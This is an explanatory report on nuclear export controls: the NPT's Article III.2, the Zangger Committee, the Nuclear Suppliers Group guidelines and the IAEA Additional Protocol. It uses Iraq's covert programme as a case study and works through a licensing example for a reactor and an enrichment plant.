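# Nuclear export controls: the IAEA Additional Protocol, the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, and how far they can be extended to AI

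## Why nuclear exports are controlled and which rules are binding

Nuclear export controls are the rules by which governments decide who may buy nuclear material, the equipment that makes or processes it, and the ordinary industrial goods that a weapons programme also needs. They developed around the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, measurement and inspection to check that nuclear material has not gone into weapons.

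Two later instruments now govern much of the trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an informal group of 48 governments that agree on export guidelines by consensus and apply them through their own laws. The Additional Protocol is a binding agreement between a state and the IAEA that adds to the state's safeguards agreement by widening what the state must declare and where inspectors may go. Writers on AI policy have considered both as possible templates for controlling trade in AI chips, software and models.

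### Enriched uranium and separated plutonium

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material. When a neutron splits a nucleus in this material, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei. In practice, the material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium, neither of which can be mined.

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, weapon designers prefer 90 percent or more, and the same kinds of machine can produce both. Because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, most enrichment methods use their slight difference in mass. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. An electromagnetic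 separator sends uranium ions through a magnetic field, where the lighter ions follow a tighter curve and land in a different collector. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant needs many of them.

Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it remains in the spent fuel, which is far too radioactive to handle directly. Reprocessing means dissolving that fuel in acid, behind heavy shielding, and separating the plutonium chemically. Chemical separation is possible because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the radiation makes the work difficult.

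The other parts of a bomb, such as the shaped explosives and the firing system, take skill, but a state can develop them before it has any fissile material. Albright (1997) drew on his part in the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War for *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. He judged that Iraq could complete a weapon within a few weeks of receiving enough highly enriched uranium, if it had finished the other components. But the CIA thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material itself.

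The IAEA's planning figures support the same conclusion. The agency estimates that a state would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components, and three to twelve months to do so with low-enriched uranium, according to a briefing by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC, 2025). NPEC thinks the estimate for low-enriched uranium is too long. It also notes that the IAEA aims to detect the loss of weapon-usable metal within one month, and that a state could finish converting the metal before then. It concludes that timely detection is not possible. If NPEC is right, inspecting finished material comes too late, and the better time to intervene is when a state tries to obtain an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

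### Article III.2 and the Zangger Committee

Article III.2 of the NPT, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), sets a condition on nuclear sales to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes. It covers source material (natural or depleted uranium and thorium), special fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and equipment or other material "especially designed or prepared" for making, processing or using special fissionable material. A party may supply these things only if the nuclear material involved is "subject to the safeguards required by this Article". A country may therefore sell a reactor abroad, provided that IAEA inspectors keep account of the fuel that goes in and the plutonium that comes out.

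Article III of the NPT covers material and equipment but not technology, so it doesn't apply to centrifuge drawings, training courses or computer programs. It also leaves out dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. A precision lathe, for example, can cut centrifuge parts or car parts and is not especially designed for either. The parties have long known about this omission. At the 2022 NPT review conference, the chair of the committee that dealt with export controls wrote that some dual-use items "not identified in article III" still matter to proliferation, although the conference did not agree on a final text.

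The treaty also does not define "especially designed or prepared". Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle what the phrase meant and how to apply it without undercutting one another commercially. The group, later called the Zangger Committee, produced two memoranda, one on nuclear material and one on equipment. Together these became known as the "trigger list", because exporting a listed item triggers IAEA safeguards. The committee now has 39 members and still only interprets Article III.2, so it has no mandate over dual-use goods.

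### India's test and the London guidelines

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate that treaty, and it exposed a weakness on the suppliers' side.

In 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London. The NSG's own history, reprinted in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), traces these meetings to the lesson that buyers could misuse technology transferred for peaceful purposes. This second forum could include suppliers outside the NPT, which the Zangger Committee could not. France, a major exporter, did not join the treaty until 1992. More governments took part between 1976 and 1978, and in 1978 the group published guidelines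 with its own trigger list. Unlike Article III.2, the current guidelines also cover technology and software for the listed items.

The change in attitude affected exports before the guidelines appeared. Iraq tried in the 1970s to buy a natural-uranium reactor from Canada and from France. Albright reports that both attempts failed, partly because suppliers had tightened their controls after the Indian test. But in 1976 France sold Iraq a 40-megawatt research reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981, shortly before it was due to start operating. The suppliers' group was inactive from 1978 until 1991. Its guidelines stayed in place during that time, and its trigger list still covered only goods made for nuclear use.

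### What Iraq bought and what it hid

Iraq had been an NPT party since 1969, and its safeguards agreement covered all its nuclear material. After the Israeli raid, Iraq's leaders decided to enrich uranium in secret and spent more than a billion dollars on at least five methods.

Export controls influenced which uranium enrichment methods Iraq chose. According to Albright, a 1981 Iraqi study favoured electromagnetic separation because the United States had declassified much of the technology after the Second World War, Iraqi workshops could build the prototypes, and neither the main equipment nor the software was on international control lists. Gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, required many items that were on the lists, and Iraq made little progress with it. Iraq's laser programme did even worse. Iraqi scientists told IAEA inspectors that export controls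 and refusals by suppliers had kept them from buying critical equipment, above all copper vapour lasers.

Iraq turned to European, mostly German, firms and experts for centrifuges. In August 1988 a German centrifuge specialist, Bruno Stemmler, travelled to Baghdad with two secret assembly drawings, and he later handed over about 70 classified reports. Another German, Karl Heinz Schaab, supplied about 90 more, along with about 40 finished carbon-fibre rotor tubes. Iraq also bought many ordinary industrial goods, including very strong maraging steel, carbon fibre, motors, frequency converters and a balancing machine. Until they had that machine, the Iraqis did not understand why their rotors wobbled. Iraq received some centrifuge parts as samples during negotiations over machine tools. About twenty Iraqis took courses in vacuum technology and welding at the German company Interatom, and they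 told inspectors that they had slipped into restricted areas there to copy the piping. Iraq eventually had enough special metals and components for thousands of centrifuges.

The IAEA-published history of the NSG, which does not name Iraq, explains that this was possible because an NPT party could buy dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and use them to build items that they did. That explanation is sound but does not account for Stemmler's drawings, which were already secret and which a longer list of controlled machine tools would not have kept in Germany. Despite its purchases, Iraq had enriched little uranium by the time of the war. By Albright's count, the electromagnetic programme had produced about 1,300 grams of low-enriched uranium and virtually no highly enriched uranium, while the centrifuge programme was still testing single machines. Tighter controls at the end of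 the 1980s kept Iraq from obtaining a full set of parts for its 50 test centrifuges, and the United Nations embargo of August 1990 stopped it from getting the rest of its manufacturing equipment.

Inspectors learned the extent of all this only after the war, when the Security Council gave them far wider powers than they had under safeguards. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), written by a member of the IAEA inspection team, describes nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported, some of it from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq had built an electromagnetic enrichment plant that it passed off as a transformer factory, and it was building a duplicate at a remote site further north. It had buried Tarmiya's power lines to conceal how much electricity the plant used. Iraq moved the separators' huge magnets from camp to camp, and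 inspectors photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying such equipment out of a military base while guards held the rest of the team at the gate. Later inspections found what Thorne calls a "large, secure, well-funded, and highly successful procurement network".

Iraq admitted little at first, even under a Security Council order. According to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' compilation of inspection reports, Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 listed 23 buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre and one uranium plant, but omitted the enrichment sites, the centrifuge workshops and the weapons laboratories. Iraq had also separated about five grams of plutonium at Tuwaitha.

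### Why inspectors missed it

Before the war, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year. They inspected two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which Thorne estimated took up little more than a quarter of the site. From 1987, Iraq was running electromagnetic separators in another building there. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, also reported that part of the covert programme was close to the research the IAEA was inspecting.

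The inspectors were doing their job as they and the IAEA's member states then understood it. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires, a state reports its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the report against measurements. According to an article in the IAEA Bulletin (1997), the standard agreement confined routine visits to previously agreed points inside a plant and encouraged inspectors to become preoccupied with small discrepancies in the accounts of declared sites. Uranium missing from the accounts altogether would not show up as a discrepancy. Richard Hooper, who later managed the reform of the system, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (2003) that inspectors had worked on the "tacit assumption" that a state's initial report was complete.

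The law did not require them to assume this. Hooper stresses that the agreements gave the agency the right and the duty to apply safeguards to all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not. The restraint came from practice and politics. According to another piece in the IAEA Bulletin (1997), some governments held that the agency should verify declarations and not go on "fishing expeditions" for anything else. They were also uneasy about the agency using information from other countries' intelligence services.

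The accounts did work for declared material. The first post-war team quickly located most of the safeguarded fuel, including highly enriched uranium that the Iraqis had buried in farmland during the bombing. But accounting alone could not have prevented the fuel's misuse. In August 1990 Iraq's leaders had ordered a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from the fuel and build one bomb within six months, which was about the interval between inspections. The programme fell behind schedule, and the bombing of January 1991 stopped it.

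### The reforms of 1992 and 1997

The suppliers acted first, when the NSG met in Warsaw in 1992 and adopted separate guidelines for dual-use goods. These are now called Part 2, and the 1978 guidelines became Part 1. The NSG also made new sales of trigger-list items to non-nuclear-weapon states conditional on safeguards covering all of the buyer's nuclear activities. A committee of the 1990 NPT review conference had already recommended that suppliers require such safeguards and coordinate their controls on goods outside Article III.2, and the evidence from Iraq made those recommendations much harder to ignore.

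Reform of inspection took longer, because part of it needed states' consent. The IAEA's governing board first reaffirmed the agency's existing powers, including the right to demand a special inspection where it suspected undeclared material. In December 1993 the IAEA's staff presented a reform plan, Programme 93+2. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) recounts that they divided the plan's measures by legal authority. Some could begin at once under existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples at enrichment plants to look for traces of undeclared work. Others, mainly fuller declarations and access to more places, needed a new legal instrument. A committee with 61 participating states drafted this instrument, the Model Additional Protocol, weighing the agency's need for information against the states' wish to protect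 their commercial and other legitimate interests. The board approved it on 15 May 1997.

Iraq had exploited two separate weaknesses, and each reform dealt with one of them. The dual-use guidelines concern what a country can buy, while the Additional Protocol makes it harder to hide what it has bought or built. The two reforms also have very different legal standing.

### A ladder of legal force

The highest-ranking rule is Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which binds every party to the treaty. A member government that allowed the sale of reactor fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards would therefore breach international law.

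The NPT requires each non-nuclear-weapon party to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and that agreement, rather than the treaty itself, creates the specific duties. Iran's agreement has been in force since 15 May 1974, according to an IAEA (2026) report to the agency's board. Iran failed to report on the nuclear facilities affected by the attacks of June 2025. A later IAEA (2026) report records that on 7 November 2025 the agency reminded Iran that such a report "is a requirement under its NPT Safeguards Agreement".

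An Additional Protocol is just as binding, but only on a state that has brought one into force. The 1997 model text is not itself binding. According to Hooper's article for the IAEA, the board had approved 78 individual protocols by April 2003, and 32 were in force. The 46 that were not in force gave inspectors no new legal rights.

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every member of the United Nations without needing its signature. That includes Pakistan, which has never joined the NPT. Every state must "take and enforce effective measures to establish domestic controls" against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including controls on related materials. The resolution has no control list and lets each government judge what is appropriate. The NSG offers its guidelines as a ready-made way to comply, but this does not make them compulsory.

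The Zangger Committee's understandings have "no status in international law", according to the committee's own account in the NPT Briefing Book. Each member declares separately that it will follow them through its own legislation. In November 2025, for instance, the committee narrowed its entry on heavy water, a liquid that some reactors need, to exports for use in nuclear reactors. The change applies to exporters only once their government writes it into national rules.

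The NSG guidelines have the same standing, although they cover more goods and more suppliers. According to the group's history, they are not legally binding, but participants commit to applying them through national law. In Warsaw in 1992, for example, governments adopted a far-reaching condition of sale without a treaty or ratification, so a participant that ignored it would break a political promise to the others. The group does not vote on individual sales, and each government decides the licence applications it receives.

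The national licence requirement therefore has the lowest standing internationally, but it is the rule that actually stops a shipment. It binds the exporting company, and courts can punish a breach. In the late 1980s Iraq ordered a Swiss machine for winding carbon-fibre rotors. The machine needed a computer-controlled part from the German company Siemens, and Albright found that difficulty in getting a German export licence for the part delayed the machine for months. The embargo then stopped the machine in Jordan, and it never reached Iraq.

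Nearly all of these documents carry an IAEA number beginning with INFCIRC, which can mislead readers about which ones are binding. INFCIRC stands for "information circular", a series in which the agency publishes texts for its member states. The NSG's guidelines are INFCIRC/254, but the IAEA neither wrote them nor enforces them. When the group's Argentine chair sent in a revised history of the NSG in April 2026, the agency wrote in its cover note only that it was reproducing the text "for the information of all Member States". The series also includes Iran's safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/214), which is binding, and the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which is a template. Whether a text binds a state depends on what that state has accepted. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces a paragraph from an older circular,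 INFCIRC/66, under which the circular's provisions become legally binding only when a safeguards agreement that incorporates them enters into force.

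## Goods made for nuclear use: the Trigger List and the conditions of sale

A company that wants to export a coolant pump for a reactor applies to its own government for a licence. The licensing officer checks whether the pump is on the Trigger List, and then whether the sale meets the conditions attached to it. Both the list and the conditions are in Part 1 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) guidelines, *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), which has eighteen paragraphs of rules and three annexes. Annex A contains the Trigger List and its definitions, Annex B describes the listed equipment in more detail, and Annex C covers physical protection.

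The IAEA published the latest revision, INFCIRC/254/Rev.15/Part 1, on 21 April 2026. Its conditions of sale appear to be the same as in 2023. Slides that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) showed at that year's NPT review conference use the same paragraph numbers as the 2023 text. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), delivered there for the group's chair, describes the changes adopted from 2023 to 2025 as changes to the control lists.

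Those conditions apply to sales to non-nuclear-weapon states, which include most of the suppliers. According to the group's history, which the IAEA circulated in 2026, most members import much of what their nuclear industries need, and they must give a seller the same assurances that a country outside the group would.

### What the Trigger List covers

The list starts with the nuclear material that Article III.2 of the NPT covers. It then covers reactors, as well as heavy water and very pure graphite, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. It also includes plants for five processes: enriching uranium, making fuel, reprocessing spent fuel, producing heavy water, and converting uranium and plutonium into the chemical forms that other plants need.

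Small amounts of nuclear material are exempt. The yearly limits for any one recipient country are 500 kilograms of natural uranium, 1,000 kilograms each of depleted uranium and thorium, and 50 "effective grams" of plutonium or enriched uranium. In IAEA accounting, an effective gram of plutonium is a gram, but for uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the number of effective grams is the weight in grams times the square of the enrichment. Fifty effective grams is about 31 kilograms of reactor fuel at 4 percent enrichment (50 ÷ 0.04²), but only about 62 grams of uranium at 90 percent.

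Most equipment is on the list only if it is "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, a phrase taken from the treaty. Neither the treaty nor the guidelines give a general definition of the phrase, but Annex B explains it through examples. Its entry on primary coolant pumps, which circulate water through a reactor's core, mentions elaborate seals against leakage, motors enclosed with the pump, heavy rotating masses, and certification to the strictest nuclear class of an American engineering code. An officer can look for these features in the drawings and order documents. An ordinary industrial water pump, even a powerful one, lacks them and is not on the list.

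Heavy water and graphite have no design features that show what the buyer wants them for, so the list defines them by both specification and use. Graphite counts if it is for a reactor, the shipment exceeds one kilogram, its density is above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre, and its impurities absorb no more neutrons than five parts per million of boron would. British exporters need a licence for nuclear-grade graphite whatever its use, according to the UK government's *Exporting items on the 'Trigger List'* (2025), but it counts as a Trigger List item only when it is going into a reactor.

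The list is also illustrative, so the rules can apply to items it does not name. Annex B's reactor entry covers the vessel, the equipment that controls the power level, and the parts that hold or touch the primary coolant. It names ten kinds of item within that scope, including control rods, fuelling machines and steam generators, and each government keeps the right to apply the rules to anything else within it. The entry on reprocessing has a similar clause, which is useful because most reprocessing plants follow the same basic steps but use different machines and layouts. If the list were closed, a buyer could order an unlisted machine that did the same job as a listed one.

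This flexibility makes the rules less certain. Two governments can reasonably disagree about whether an unnamed part is covered, and this gets harder to judge as parts get smaller. A buyer could defeat the controls by ordering a reactor in pieces. The guidelines ask governments to prevent this, but nearly half a century after the first version they still contain no agreed definition of a component, and governments promise only to "continue to seek a workable definition".

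The controls also cover "technology", meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. This can be technical data, such as blueprints and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. The same rules apply to software made for a listed item. Under these definitions, the centrifuge drawings that Bruno Stemmler took to Baghdad in 1988 would need a licence. The welding and vacuum courses that Iraqis attended at Interatom are a harder case, because those skills are useful in many industries. The controls exempt basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain, and they apply only "to the extent permitted by national legislation".

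Suppliers have often had to add detail after a buyer or a new process exposed a gap. Equipment for electromagnetic separation, Iraq's preferred method, got its own detailed list only in April 1994, when the Zangger Committee expanded its enrichment section. The committee's 2026 paper in the NPT Briefing Book calls this the section's most significant expansion to date. The NSG and the committee now coordinate their lists. The NSG's members agree on changes every year, but the IAEA officially publishes them only every three years. Each government may act on the yearly notice or wait for the official text, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines* page, so two suppliers can use slightly different lists.

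### The conditions for every sale

If an item is on the list, the exporting government needs promises from the buyer's government, because a power company cannot bind the state it operates in. Paragraph 2 requires a formal assurance that excludes any use resulting in "any nuclear explosive device", including one that the buyer describes as peaceful.

In Britain, a specialist unit in the energy ministry requests the assurances, often by asking for a diplomatic note. The request names the exporter and the final user, and describes the goods in the Trigger List's terms. The buyer's government may question its own nuclear regulator or the company before it answers. *Exporting items on the 'Trigger List'* advises exporters to allow four months, although some replies come within weeks and a few take more than a year. Governments outside the NSG tend to take longer. The British unit can speed up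 repeat sales by reusing an earlier assurance or relying on a nuclear cooperation agreement.

Paragraph 3 deals with theft and unauthorised use. The buyer must protect nuclear material and facilities in line with IAEA recommendations. The two governments should agree on the level of protection and have to settle who is responsible for security during transport. The buyer's government carries out these measures on its own territory, so the seller depends largely on that government's competence.

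Paragraph 4 requires the buyer to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, a condition the group adopted in 1992. The Zangger Committee's conditions, which concern exports to states outside the NPT, require safeguards only on the exported item and the material it produces or processes, not on the buyer's other plants. Under the committee's rules alone, a state outside the treaty could put an imported reactor under inspection while making plutonium for bombs in one it had built itself. Paragraph 4 is meant to stop suppliers from helping such a state at all.

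The buyer must also accept fallback measures in case safeguards fail later. If its comprehensive safeguards agreement ends, it must conclude another agreement with the IAEA that covers the supplied items and whatever they have produced. If the IAEA decides that it can no longer apply safeguards, the buyer and the supplier should arrange their own verification. If the buyer refuses that verification, it should let the supplier take the goods back. A buyer could plausibly return fresh fuel or spare parts, but much less plausibly a power reactor that has been running for ten years.

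The requirement for comprehensive safeguards has two exceptions. A supplier may sell what is essential for the safe operation of an existing plant if that plant is under safeguards. The requirement also does not apply to agreements or contracts drawn up on or before 3 April 1992 or, for a government that adopted the guidelines later, before the date it did so. Both exceptions have caused disputes. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, recounts that Russia relied on both for sales to India between the late 1990s and 2007, and that China used the second for reactors in Pakistan. Other members objected that the older documents contained no real commitment to supply anything. The guidelines do not say how specific an old agreement must be, so the exporting government could adopt the reading that suited it.

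Under paragraph 9, a buyer may pass the goods on only if the next recipient gives the same assurances the buyer gave. The same rule applies to listed items that come from a supplied plant or are made with supplied technology. The original supplier must also consent before anyone passes on the most sensitive goods, which are heavy water, material usable in weapons, and plants, equipment or technology for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water production. Its consent is also required if the goods would be leaving a state that does not require comprehensive safeguards of its own customers.

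The consent rule also applies to copies. A state that buys an enrichment plant and builds a second one using the same physical or chemical process needs the original supplier's consent to export the second. British officials ask for a promise not to re-export any Trigger List item without consent. This is broader than paragraph 9 requires, but paragraph 4 allows individual states to add such conditions.

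Suppliers also have to consider whether the buyer can keep its promises about re-export. In a revision that the IAEA published in 2006, the group added a clause under which suppliers should consider restraint when the buyer has not developed effective controls on exports and on goods passing through its ports. A government with no working licensing system can do little to keep such a promise, even if it is sincere.

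Finally, under paragraph 10, even when a sale meets every other condition, suppliers should authorise it only if they are satisfied that it will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons or end up in acts of nuclear terrorism. The group adopted this non-proliferation principle in 1994, and Reitmann connects it with the discovery of Iraq's programme. Iraq was a party to the NPT with comprehensive safeguards, so an officer who only checked documents could have approved a sale to it. An officer cannot use the principle to excuse a missing safeguards agreement.

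Because the principle depends on each government's judgement, two suppliers with different intelligence or alliances can reach opposite conclusions about the same buyer. According to the group's own history, circulated by the IAEA, suppliers have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

### Stricter rules for enrichment and reprocessing

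Paragraph 6 asks suppliers to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, especially to a state where more than one NSG government has refused dual-use exports to local companies or organisations and those refusals are still active. Suppliers should not authorise the sale of such a plant, or of equipment or technology for one, unless the recipient meets all six criteria in paragraph 6(a):

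1. It is a party to the NPT and complies fully with its obligations under the treaty.
2. It has no serious safeguards problem before the IAEA. The agency's staff must not have reported it for a serious breach in a report that the board is still considering, or as a state where they currently cannot apply safeguards. Nor may the board still be calling on it to take further steps to comply or to build confidence in its programme. The criterion no longer applies if the board or the Security Council later decides that there are adequate assurances.
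3. It adheres to the NSG guidelines and has reported to the Security Council that it has effective export controls under Resolution 1540.
4. It has an agreement with the supplier's government that includes assurances on non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and retransfer.
5. It has promised the supplier to apply agreed standards of physical protection, based on current international guidelines.
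6. It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and adheres to accepted international safety conventions.

The first criterion excludes India from these sales, even though the group exempted it from the comprehensive safeguards condition in 2008. Some of the other criteria are easier to satisfy. For example, a state can declare that it follows the NSG guidelines by writing to the IAEA, and the group does not verify this. The second criterion is harder to get around because it depends on the findings of the IAEA's inspectors and board.

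Paragraph 6(c) also requires the recipient to have brought into force both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Signing a protocol is not enough. "Pending" a protocol, a state may instead qualify if it is carrying out appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional system of accounting for and controlling nuclear material that the IAEA's board has approved. The wording fits Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's nuclear material through a joint agency. Although "pending" suggests a temporary arrangement, the paragraph sets no deadline.

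The protocol matters more here than for most other exports, because a country that learns to run an enrichment plant could use those skills in a second, undeclared plant. Material accounting at the first plant would not reveal the second.

The supplier should also consult the other NSG governments about the non-proliferation terms before the sale goes ahead. It should encourage the buyer to accept the supplier or other countries as partners in the plant, instead of keeping it purely national.

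Paragraph 7 applies only to enrichment plants, equipment and technology. The supplier should seek a legally binding promise that nobody will modify or operate the resulting plant to produce uranium enriched above 20 percent, and should design the plant to make such enrichment as difficult as practicable. The limit is well above what power-reactor fuel needs, but an operator could rearrange the machines to exceed it, so the limit still depends on inspection.

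The other main restriction in paragraph 7 is meant to prevent buyers from copying enrichment technology. It covers methods that had worked on a significant scale by the end of 2008, including the gas centrifuge. Suppliers should avoid, as far as practicable, sharing how to design and manufacture the machines. They should also seek terms that let the buyer run the plant but not reproduce it, which in effect means supplying sealed machines. The buyer still gets the information it needs for regulation, safe installation and operation.

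Companies and states that jointly develop an enrichment method may share the underlying technology with one another, so the ban on copying restricts customers more than partners. For newer methods, the restrictions on transfers must apply before the developers deploy a prototype. The group reviews these arrangements every five years. Tropepi reported that in 2024 the members endorsed a review that found no need to change the rules on newer technology.

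Paragraph 7 is worded more softly than paragraph 6. Suppliers "should not authorise" a sale to a state that fails the six criteria, but they only have to "seek" the 20 percent limit and the terms against copying. The guidelines also state that paragraph 7 may not take away the rights of states that meet the criteria, and they refer to Article IV of the NPT, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy. A buyer that meets the criteria can therefore argue that a supplier should not use paragraph 7 to rule out the sale.

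### A reactor and an enrichment plant for the same state

Suppose a non-nuclear-weapon state wants to buy a 1,000-megawatt power reactor with its first load of fuel, and a centrifuge plant to make the later loads. The state is a party to the NPT, has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force and has a clean record with the IAEA. It follows the NSG guidelines and meets the other criteria in paragraph 6(a). It has no Additional Protocol and belongs to no regional accounting system.

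| Condition | Power reactor | Enrichment plant |
|---|---|---|
| No-explosives assurance (2) | Applies; the state gives it | Applies; the state gives it |
| Physical protection (3) | Applies; the state agrees | Applies; the state agrees |
| Comprehensive safeguards and fallback measures (4) | Applies; the state meets it | Applies; the state meets it |
| Six criteria (6(a)) | Does not apply | Applies; the state meets all six |
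| Additional Protocol or regional alternative (6(c)) | Does not apply | **Applies; the state fails** |
| 20 percent limit and no copying (7) | Does not apply | The supplier should seek both |
| Retransfer (9) | Later recipients give the same assurances | The supplier must also consent to resale of the plant or a copy |
| Non-proliferation principle (10) | The supplier must be satisfied | The supplier must be satisfied |

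The reactor sale can go ahead. The officer collects the assurances, confirms that the safeguards agreement is in force and considers whether anything about the buyer raises concern under paragraph 10. The sale carries some risk because the reactor will produce plutonium in its spent fuel. But the buyer would need a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, and that plant would fall under paragraph 6. Paragraph 8 also encourages the supplier, where practicable, to include a term in the sale agreement requiring both governments to agree before anyone reprocesses the fuel.

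The enrichment sale fails at paragraph 6(c) because the state lacks an Additional Protocol. The protocol is not one of the six criteria, so an officer who stopped after checking those would miss the problem. The state cannot make up for the missing protocol with a stronger promise about the 20 percent limit. The sale of a few specially designed centrifuge parts would fail for the same reason, since the rule covers equipment and technology as well as complete plants.

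The state could bring a protocol into force and apply again, or it could keep buying enriched fuel from abroad. Paragraph 12 encourages the second option by calling on suppliers to help buyers obtain fuel on the international market. That is probably more practical for many countries with one or two reactors. But a state that wants its own enrichment plant for national independence may see foreign fuel as the dependence it is trying to avoid.

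An individual supplier could refuse to sell the reactor too. Paragraph 4(e) lets any government add its own conditions, such as requiring an Additional Protocol for every nuclear sale. But the buyer could then turn to a supplier that requires only the common minimum.

### When suppliers should stop

Paragraph 17 sets out what suppliers should do if a buyer meets the conditions of sale but later breaks its promises. If one or more suppliers believe that a buyer has violated its understandings with them, for instance by exploding a nuclear device or illegally ending safeguards, they should promptly consult the others through diplomatic channels to establish the facts. During the consultations, each supplier should consider suspending sales of listed items, and none should undercut measures another may take. If the consultations confirm a violation, the suppliers should agree on a response,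 which may include ending nuclear sales to that country.

Suppliers should also consider suspending sales if the IAEA reports a serious breach of a safeguards agreement, while the agency investigates. They "support the suspension" of sales if the agency's board finds a state in non-compliance, requires it to take specific steps to return to compliance, or decides that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. In those cases, they must also hold an extraordinary meeting within one month to compare national policies and decide on a response. Because the last of these conditions does not require proof of diversion, a state cannot escape the provisions by keeping inspectors out.

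Most of this procedure followed a decision the NSG made in Oslo in 2005. The guidelines leave the decision to stop sales to each government or to the Security Council, so there is no automatic embargo. A single member can therefore prevent a joint response and go on selling, unless the Security Council or some other binding obligation forbids it. A buyer with several possible suppliers is affected most by whether the one it depends on decides to stop. Even after the board has acted, the provisions on suspension do not apply to sales under the reactor-safety exception in paragraph 4(b).

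## Dual-use goods: the control list and the catch-all rule

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted separate rules for precision lathes, carbon fibre and other ordinary industrial goods that are not on the Trigger List. The group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), known as Part 2, contain ten paragraphs of rules and an annex that lists the goods.

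The IAEA published the current revision, INFCIRC/254/Rev.13/Part 2, on 21 April 2026. It includes the changes the group agreed in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In the group's slides from May 2026, the ten paragraphs have the same numbers and subjects as in the July 2023 text. Members change the technical values in the annex more often, and they revised one entry in 2025.

### From the basic principle to a licence

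Under paragraph 2, the basic principle, a government should not authorise the sale of a listed item for use in a "nuclear explosive activity" or an "unsafeguarded nuclear fuel-cycle activity" in a non-nuclear-weapon state. It should also refuse if there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert the item to one of these activities or to nuclear terrorism, or if the sale would work against the aim of preventing proliferation. An officer can therefore refuse a sale without proof that the buyer is working on a bomb, and each government decides for itself how much risk is unacceptable.

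Paragraph 3 defines the two forbidden uses. A nuclear explosive activity is any work on a nuclear explosive device or its parts, from research and design to testing and maintenance. An unsafeguarded fuel-cycle activity is work on a reactor, or on a plant that converts, enriches, reprocesses or stores nuclear material or makes it into fuel, where there is no obligation to accept IAEA safeguards. Work on a heavy water plant also counts if there is no such obligation on the nuclear material produced or used with its heavy water. This second definition applies regardless of motive, so it covers building a power reactor outside safeguards even if the state wants only the electricity.

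The definition also covers sites where a state fails to meet a safeguards obligation. Otherwise, the rule would not apply to a case like Iraq's, where a state with comprehensive safeguards hid its enrichment work.

Paragraph 4 requires governments to have licensing rules, enforcement and penalties, and it gives their officers nine factors to weigh:

- (a) whether the buyer's country belongs to the NPT, or to a similar treaty such as one of the regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, and has comprehensive safeguards in force;
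- (b) if it belongs to no such treaty, whether it has or is building nuclear plants outside safeguards;
- (c) whether the item suits the stated use, and the stated use suits the buyer;
- (d) whether the item is for an enrichment or reprocessing plant;
- (e) whether the country's government supports non-proliferation and keeps its obligations;
- (f) whether the recipients have bought goods secretly or illegally;
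- (g) whether a government has refused this end-user before, or the end-user has misused an earlier purchase;
- (h) whether there is a risk of nuclear terrorism;
- (i) whether weak export and transit controls in the country could let the item, or a copy, go on to a third country.

The guidelines don't weight the factors or set a pass mark. This is the main difference from Part 1, where a sale normally requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In Part 2, safeguards are half of factor (a). A car-parts maker in Pakistan, which has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, can in principle buy a listed milling machine if the officer finds the order convincing. The officer can also turn down a company in an NPT party with a clean record because of factor (c) alone.

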